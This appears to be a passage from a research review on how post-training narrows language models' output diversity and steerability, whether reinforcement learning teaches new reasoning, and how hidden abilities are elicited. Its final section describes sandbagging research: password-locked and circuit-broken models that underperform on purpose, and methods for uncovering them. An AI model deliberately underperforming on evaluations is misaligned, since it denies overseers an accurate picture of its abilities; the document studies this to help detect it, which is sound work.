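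Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. They tested only one such change, which is too few to show this. Verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities, recovered a good deal of variety in another open assistant.

Prompts do seem to have limits, though. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 assistants for stories directly, after brainstorming ideas, and several at a time with an instruction to vary them. Brainstorming and asking for several stories at once could increase variety, especially the latter, but the assistants' stories remained much less varied than those of their base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger assistants mostly wrote less varied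 stories than smaller assistants. Some of the missing variety is therefore only hidden, but the prompts tried so far have not recovered the rest.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. That loss of variety is harmless, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

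Suppose a base model's answers have an average distance of 0.30, or 0.20 if we count only the correct ones, and the assistant's figures are 0.12 and 0.10. Total diversity has fallen by 0.18, and diversity among correct answers by 0.10. About 56% of the loss is then a real narrowing of good answers, and the rest comes from making fewer mistakes. The actual shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
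|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Under 10% |

The programming figures probably understate the narrowing, because embeddings made for ordinary text compare programs crudely. When Karouzos and colleagues instead compared the structure of correct programs, Think's programs were noticeably more alike than the base model's. The method also requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so a weak model's score may come mainly from easier problems.

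The trade-off is good for a user who wants one right answer. On GSM8K, every model solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded 93% of the time for Think and 56% for the base model. The base model could already solve these problems, but not reliably.

Low diversity among a model's answers limits how much it gains from sampling many of them. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think had little left to gain and its answers were nearly identical. A fairer comparison is between Think with its reasoning switched off and an RL-Zero model, which both scored about 49% on an algebra test. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting this way raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On HumanEval, Instruct scored 81.2% to Think's 87.7%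 with one attempt, but 98.2% to Think's 95.7% with 16.

Stories have no correct answers, so GPT-4.1 mini judged their quality. Both final assistants won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's stories, but an index of the number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini may favour the style of other assistants. It also compared stories in pairs, so its judgements did not reflect how similar the 16 stories were to one another. For someone who wants a single competent story, the assistant is probably still the better choice at this model size.

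### Can training bring variety back?

Instruction tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think checkpoint that had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. After training on answers from a wider range of sources, the model had regained a median of 40% of that loss. In the opinion-survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring small assistants within 10% of human variety.

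By the test, this variety had become harder to reach but had not disappeared. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the new training data were varied and the models may have learned variety from them instead of recovering what pretraining had taught. Instruct's second round of tuning was also large, at about 2.2 million examples.

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss. They argue that instruction tuning teaches a model both how to answer well and which subjects and ideas to choose. Developers want the model to learn how to answer well, but its choice of subjects and ideas comes from a small dataset and replaces the much wider range in the pretraining data.

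Annotation-anchored training uses short tags that describe a text's topic, setting, characters and other features. In pretraining, tags come before each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of them. In instruction tuning, tags come between the request and the response but are excluded from the loss. The model therefore learns to write a good response that fits the tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user later asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a location in Baghdad, then writes a story that fits them.

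Springer and colleagues trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters this way. They had another model label eight features of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and averaged the entropy of the labels. At the largest size, the ordinary base model scored 8.56. Ordinary instruction tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the new method reached 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with the new method and 62.4% with ordinary tuning.

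The same anchored model scored only 7.01 when it wrote stories without generating tags first. Most of its extra variety was still in the network but did not appear in its direct answers, so here the variety was hidden in the strict sense.

Adding tags only in instruction tuning worked less well. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06 that way, compared with 6.64 after ordinary tuning and 7.67 with tags in both stages. Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot recover the variety, but they tested only whether one kind of post-training could preserve it in small models. The partial recovery in Olmo 3 suggests that broader training data can restore some of it.

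### Cannot or will not?

A narrow default does little harm if the assistant still follows requests for other kinds of answers, because users can usually ask for what they want. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat by default but give a vegan one to a user who mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean a narrowing of what a model does without instructions, and "steerability loss" to mean a decline in its ability to adopt a requested perspective. They tested whether training that causes default collapse also causes steerability loss.

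Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, where each of two answers reflects a reasonable value. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each training run rewarded only one side of one dimension. The researchers then tested the models on new questions, including some on topics absent from training.

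A model can fail to take the other side for two reasons. It may be unable to tell which answer fits the requested value, or it may be able to tell and still choose the other answer. To separate "can't" from "won't", Dierking and colleagues described a value and asked only which answer expressed it. A question counted as recognised if the model was right for both values, and as steerable if it followed both when told to. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 over 12 runs:

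| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Most failures were of the "can't" kind, since the models that stopped following the other side usually stopped recognising it too. The last column shows the results of further training on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates the models could be steered again, though their default mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put it. That training had made the ability to take the other side harder to reach but had not removed it.

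A model's default can collapse without the model losing steerability. In DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with a penalty weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. The default also collapsed despite some disagreement among raters. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, a reward model trained on a 75–25 split produced a 93% default for the majority's side, about the same as the 92% from unanimous raters. A 55–45 split produced 70%.

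"Can't" is too strong a word for some of these failures, because the result depends on the format. All the training used multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues then removed the options and asked the Llama models to argue for the untrained side in their own words. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The models therefore still leaned towards the requested side in prose, even though they almost never picked it from a list, so the multiple-choice format had hidden some of the ability they still had.

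The link between recognition and steerability is also less certain than the table suggests. Before this training, Llama followed both sides on more questions than it recognised, so recognition cannot be strictly necessary for steerability. The prompts for the two tasks are worded almost identically, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that practice on one may carry over to the other. They also trained each model on a single value, whereas a commercial assistant learns from a mixture of aims, so the near-total loss of steerability is not an estimate of what ordinary post-training does.

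A second experiment, with political survey questions, suggests that recognition training does more than reverse the effect of one-sided training. The original Llama model could follow the positions of both very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on 46% of the questions. One-sided training reduced this to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. Because the final score is 20 points above the original, the model must have either learned the additional ability from the recognition questions or already had it without showing it before the experiment began.

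## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

A program that starts from random moves can become stronger at Go than any human player through reinforcement learning alone, so it must have learned all of its skill during training. Many researchers expected language models to improve in the same way through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. RLVR does raise scores sharply, but a language model starts from pretraining, and RLVR can reward only correct answers that the model already produces sometimes. A higher score may therefore mean that the model can solve new problems, or only that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve rarely.

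Researchers have tried to tell new abilities from old ones in two ways. Some give the base model many attempts at each problem and count how many problems it solves at least once. Others change how the base model writes its answer, without training it, and measure how much of the trained model's advantage this recovers.

### Many attempts by the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. For mathematics, it compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR. The models had up to 128 attempts at each problem in most tests, and up to 1,024 in two small sets of competition problems. Similar tests covered programming and mathematics problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

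The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one after 128 attempts. A 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

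In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to 0.1%, which can happen because all answers depend on the same weights. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to about 30%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

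Reinforcement learning does not always lower a model's score over many attempts, but any gains are small. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on the same olympiad problems, and three of them raised the 256-attempt score slightly above the base model's. All six raised it on the easier MATH500. None of these gains exceeded 1.2 percentage points, while single-attempt scores on MATH500 more than doubled.

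Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning when always choosing its most probable token, but got right afterwards. When they drew random samples from the base model, it solved 23.5% of these problems on one attempt, 78% within eight, and all 29 within 64. Training had therefore fixed no problem that the base model could not already solve within 64 attempts. But these are school problems, and a model that already solves nearly a quarter of them in a single random attempt had little left to learn. The result is much weaker evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

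### Lucky guesses

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, they first discarded problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. Of the seven hard problems the base model still solved, they found sound reasoning for five and none for one, and could not decide about the other. The trained model had sound reasoning for four of its six.

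Their standard was fairly lenient. One of the two AIME solutions they print as correct is for a problem about a town whose residents own up to four kinds of thing. The base model's first try gave a negative number of residents, so it started again and eventually reached the right answer, 73. Its method was valid, but the answer was right only by luck, because two addition errors cancelled out. It added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

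The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing cannot explain it because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. The count can also detect when training has widened a model's range of ability. After distillation, in which it learned from DeepSeek R1's written-out solutions, a 7B Qwen model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues also conclude, more boldly, that all the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models. Their evidence is that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The counts support the narrower claim that this kind of training made few or no new problems solvable within a few hundred attempts.

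### Training that reaches new problems

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model is able to solve. Du and colleagues also found a modest improvement in reasoning when they continued training a 1.5B model for 2,000 steps after its scores had apparently levelled off. The share of correct answers, whatever their format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This increase doesn't show that the model learned to solve any problems that were beyond the base model.

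RLVR cannot use problems just beyond a model's range, because every attempt at them fails, but a teacher can help with them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The researchers first give the model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve in 256. Finally, they apply ordinary reinforcement learning to problems that suit the model's current level. They run this cycle three times.

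In five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the new training raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. After the new training, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems they had solved before.

This is the largest expansion in any of these counts, but the figures have problems. Cai and colleagues count 86 problems that Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct could not solve before training, while the model's benchmark scores imply only 53. One of the starting models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Such low scores suggest that the test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, hid abilities the models already had. The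 teacher's solutions are also an outside source of knowledge, so the gain does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suspected that the answer would be different for agents, models that use tools over several steps. Their agent, built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, could search a small collection of paragraphs up to five times before answering. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. Making more attempts with only one search each can't make up for the missing second search.

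The researchers trained one copy by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another by imitation of expert searches on the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind:

| Questions | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
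| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On the sequential questions, the starting model did slightly better with one attempt, 36.3% to 33.5%. The model trained by reinforcement learning overtook it at about four attempts, and its lead grew to four points at 64 attempts. The pattern in mathematics is the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, specifically on tasks that need information in sequence.

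Six changed problems are too few to establish this. If training had no effect on the range, at least five of the six would still favour it about 11% of the time. The gain was also the same on questions with two independent searches, so the counts don't show that it depended on the searches being sequential. The contrast with imitation is stronger. Of the ten sequential questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine. Imitation also reduced the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15, while reinforcement learning slightly increased it.

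Zhai and colleagues think reinforcement learning gave more weight to strategies that the starting model already used, especially ones that helped it combine the retrieved paragraphs into an answer. They do not claim that the agent invented new strategies. So even if the expansion is real, the starting model might have solved the same questions if given more attempts.

### Sharpening the base model's own probabilities

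If training only makes a base model's best answers more frequent, a better way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw each complete answer y with a probability proportional to

p_base(y | x)^α

where α is greater than 1, so probable answers become more probable still. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time without looking ahead.

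Power sampling favours an unlikely first step if it leads to a high-probability solution. Suppose a solution can open with A, which has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, or B, which has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The complete answer that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three that begin with B has a probability of 0.2. With α at 2, power sampling squares these probabilities, giving a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 to A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 to B, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first step without taking the continuations into account. This gives 0.16 to A and 0.36 to B, so A is chosen only 31% of the time.

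No computer can add up the weights of all possible answers, so Karan and Du use an approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the model rewrites with its ordinary probabilities, the chance of keeping the new version is

min( 1, (p_new / p_old)^(α − 1) )

where p_new and p_old are the base model's probabilities for the two versions. A more probable version always replaces the old one. With α at 4, a version half as probable survives one time in eight. The program builds up the answer in blocks and repeats the procedure several times for each.

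Power sampling needs no training and no program to check the answers, but it takes much more computing than writing an answer once. Karan and Du report that it nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500 and did better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the subject the models were trained on. It also kept the variety that reinforcement learning loses. On those tests, the base model's probabilities were enough to pick out good solutions, as one would expect if training mostly sharpens those probabilities.

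### Format and timing

Some of what looks like better reasoning is better formatting. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into a limited number of recurring features, to track Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct through reinforcement learning. The features that grew most corresponded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. About 86% of this growth happened in the first 50 training steps.

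Next, they added the growing features to the activations of the untrained model. The share of answers that were both correct and marked in the required way rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% after training. The share that were correct, marked or not, changed only modestly. In this short run, then, reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to mark its answers so that the grading program could find them.

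Du and colleagues also identified features involved in arithmetic reasoning. Removing them lowered accuracy substantially, but adding them to the untrained model at a constant strength recovered little of the gain from training. The features seem to be needed at particular moments, and adding them at a constant strength does not reproduce that timing.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, also tried to supply the timing of reasoning steps. They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that produced that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer. Whenever the two models' top predictions for the next token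 differ, the trained model's internal state determines which category to push the base model towards.

The researchers built hybrids for nine pairs of base and trained models. In the four pairs where the trained model had learned purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered on average about 76% of the gap between the two models on three mathematics tests. For the 32B pair on GSM8K, the base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%. On the harder tests, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B models recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap. In the other five pairs, where the trained model had learned from examples of reasoning, the hybrid recovered about 11% of the gap on average.

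Choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already knows, and that training on a teacher's examples teaches it new ones.

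That conclusion is plausible, but the hybrid relies heavily on the trained model. The researchers trained the directions to make the base model predict the trained model's next token, and the trained model decides throughout when to apply them. The low figure for the other five pairs may also mean that the method failed to find the right directions. Even if the conclusion is right, knowing when to check a result is part of being able to solve hard problems, so a model that learns this has gained some ability.

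### A single opening word

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can improve its reasoning as much as reinforcement learning does. When they made Olmo 3 7B's base model begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For the base version of Qwen 3 14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

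They found these openings without using any correct answers. They took each model's most probable two-token openings and chose the one that led to the most agreement among the model's final answers. Longer answers do not explain the effect, since some other openings produced answers about twice as long but scored below the ordinary base model.

Reinforcement learning makes the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, Olmo's probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Given the same text, the trained and untrained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that. When the untrained Olmo continued an opening written by the trained model, it was as accurate as the trained model.

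"Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from what the model has learned to produce after it. In Olmo 3's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with that word. To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the midtraining. After midtraining on the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when made to start with "Chicken", and once responded to a factorisation problem by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. After midtraining on the edited data, it scored 37.2%, about the same as the 38.3% it scored with "Okay". It still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food in other contexts.

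"Okay" kept its effect even though the edited data did not contain it. The word already helped before midtraining, so the model had probably learned some of the association earlier. But the edit reduced the chance that the model would begin with "Okay" unprompted from 15% to less than one in a million.

Olmo's base model could already reason partly because its midtraining data included reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning may only need to bring those habits out. We cannot infer from this experiment how much reinforcement learning would have to teach a base model that had never seen such traces.

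### One token in 25

These interventions used different models and tests, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried several of them on the same model, the base version of Qwen 3 4B, and the same 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. For each intervention, they calculated how much of this gain it recovered:

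recovery = (score with the intervention − base score) / (trained score − base score)

Their most successful intervention mixes the two models. At every position, the program runs both models on the text so far and compares their most probable next tokens. If they match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's most probable token, which happened at about 4% of positions.

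| Method | Solved in one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | None |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

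The power sampling in the table is a variant that rewrites only from positions where the two models are likely to differ. The full method did no better on AIME. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, while a base model that always took its most probable token scored 16.7%. The full method helped on the easier MATH-500, but recovered only 18–27% of the gain in three pairs of models. Long answers seem to be part of the problem. On AIME, power sampling nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because repeated text is highly probable under the model. The weak results count against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, though a better sampler or a higher length limit might do better.

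Opening with "Alright" recovered a smaller share of the gain than Wang and colleagues found for the larger Qwen model, possibly because their reinforcement learning used easier problems and so left less of a gain to recover. Most of the 4B model's improvement came from choices after the opening.

Most of those later choices were unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". In one answer, the trained model supplied "Wait" after the total reached 809, and the base model then considered whether it had counted anything twice.

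The trained model used "Wait" nearly six times per answer, but inserting the word by rule at certain kinds of position lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. A pause helps when something needs checking but can otherwise derail the solution.

The mixture's design makes the 90.5% figure less surprising. If the base model also took its top token wherever the two models agreed, the mixture would write exactly what the trained model writes when it always takes its own top token. The 4% figure is more informative. In a typical answer of about 6,200 tokens, the trained model chose about 250 of them, and the base model could write the rest, including most of the algebra and arithmetic, so reinforcement learning did not have to teach it those skills.

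However, the trained model determined both the 250 choices and where they were made. At the same places, the base model's own top token recovered little more than "Alright" had. A club player who could take a grandmaster's move whenever the two would play differently would play like a grandmaster, but that wouldn't mean the club player had been that good all along, even if the two agreed on 96% of moves. Training therefore seems to improve the model's judgement at a small number of points. The experiment doesn't support the view that training teaches a new way of reasoning from scratch, or the view that it adds nothing.

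With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is larger than chance would easily explain, but its lead over the base model is borderline. The similar scores of the base and trained models suggest that training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, but the mixture's higher score complicates that evidence. The trained model's choices may be more useful than its own attempts suggest, because those attempts have lost variety. The mixture produced about ten different openings in 16 answers, compared with about three for the trained model.

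### Small models and short training

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. Zhang and colleagues trained their main model for 460 steps, Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 300, and the search agent learned from 200 questions. Frontier companies train much larger models and use far more computing for post-training. Yue and colleagues explicitly leave open whether more training would eventually extend a model's range beyond that of its base model. In their own run, the range shrank as training continued, whereas *ProRL* reported that it grew.

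Outside researchers cannot repeat the count on the strongest models because the companies do not release the base models. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can give the base version of its unreleased mathematics model 256 attempts at the open problems that the trained model solved in October 2026. Even that test might not answer the question, because Li and Liu's distinction between bringing out an ability and creating one depends on how many attempts are allowed.

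## Can training bring out an ability that researchers have hidden on purpose?

If an attempt to raise a model's score fails, the model may lack the ability, or the method may have been unsuitable. It is hard to tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows the best score it could reach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and an absent one can look the same in a model's behaviour. Researchers therefore test elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. They know how well such a model can do, so they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers.

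Much of this research responds to the worry that a model might one day deliberately underperform on a safety test, but it is also relevant to abilities that stay hidden by accident.

### Locking an ability behind a password

The founding study is by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For each problem x, the training data contained two examples:

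x → weak answer

password + x + password → strong answer

The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help solve the problem. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the right one.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Good demonstrations |
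|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

The researchers then trained the locked models on good demonstrations without the password. The score with the password was the target.

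### How many demonstrations it takes

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer is harder to memorise and gives the model more information than a choice among four options, which carries at most two bits.

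One demonstration can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had the skill. But the training was heavier than "one demonstration" suggests, because the researchers repeated it between 256 and 1,024 times and chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test score. The locks were also imperfect on two of the four tasks, where even training on answers from the weak model raised the score a little, though far less than good demonstrations did.

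The exception was explaining mistakes, where training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its password score, however many it received. The strong answers it gave with the password came from a model that had practised the task by reinforcement learning and had become better at it than a model trained only on the reference explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the stronger model's answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its password score. The choice of demonstrations can therefore limit how much of an ability training brings out.

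### Weaker demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Good demonstrations are not always available. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, many of them wrong, the models outscored Llama 7B but often stayed far below the scores they reached with the password. When a model surpasses the weaker model that taught it, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an earlier example in which GPT-4, trained on GPT-2's labels, outperformed GPT-2. The likely reason is that copying all of a weak model's mistakes is hard for a strong one.

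Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations if a program can judge the answers. In one version, expert iteration, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Expert iteration and repeated DPO both recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining mistakes. Both recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so bad at these problems that few answers earned a reward.

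In another test, the locked model produced seemingly random tokens unless it received the password. Reinforcement learning failed to bring out the hidden ability, although the password still unlocked it. The same could happen in an ordinary model that almost never shows an ability by default, so a failed run of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because it gave the model some successes to build on.

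### Unlocking one ability can unlock others

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on demonstrations from a single subject. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked all the others. In a model with locks on both programming and mathematics, training on one unlocked the other too. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Using a different password for each subject made little difference to these results. One interpretation is that the models had learned a general distinction between good and poor answers, and that training on any subject moved them towards good ones.

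Demonstrations from one task don't always bring out an ability hidden on another. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two locked models with 70 billion parameters, Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and a single worked answer to a science question raised its score on a computer-security test by 17 percentage points. Oak underperformed only on the security test, and demonstrations from other tasks barely improved its score there.

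Training on a single demonstration from the security test raised Oak's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had brought out, or taught, more than the researchers had hidden. Models without a lock sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science. At tic-tac-toe, one demonstration took most models to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves from the demonstration. A large gain from one demonstration is therefore not always evidence of a hidden ability.

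### Stronger locks

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that removing a lock is little evidence of a method's strength if the lock comes off easily. To make the lock harder to remove, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a second defence, circuit-breaking, to password-locked models. It trains a model to divert its internal activations from their usual course whenever the password is missing.

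According to the summary of results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing programs, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

Le and colleagues then tested a different kind of steering. They first find the direction v that separates a model's activations with the password from those without it. For each activation h, they replace the component along v with the value t that it has when the model is unlocked:

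h → h − (h · v) v + t v

In one small model, this component was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, then rose sharply. A small shift would have had no visible effect, which may be why the earlier steering failed.

The table shows how much of the gap between the locked score and the password score each method recovered on school science questions. For example, if a model scores 20% locked and 80% with the password, a method that raises its locked score to 74% has recovered 90% of the gap.

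| Method | Eleven password-locked models | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% | 19% or less |
| Setting the component to its unlocked value | 94–101% | −11% |
| Setting the component to zero | 6–101% | 19% or less |

Random noise in the weights recovered at most 3% from the password-locked models.

The new steering method needs a few examples of the model's activations when unlocked, which is a practical weakness. Two pairs of examples were enough to recover 97% of the gap in two of the models. But in a test on hazardous knowledge, a version that did not use the password recovered only about 28%. Someone studying an ordinary model has no password and may not know what its activations would look like if it performed at its best.

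The circuit-broken model still had its ability, since its score with the password was within four points of the original model's, but fine-tuning failed to bring it out. This result fits poorly with the earlier recommendation to use fine-tuning. However, Le and colleagues built this model themselves, and more or different training might have worked.

Researchers can also try to bring out a hidden ability by switching off parts of the network. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four models to answer wrongly, then recovered some of the suppressed performance by disabling a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly.

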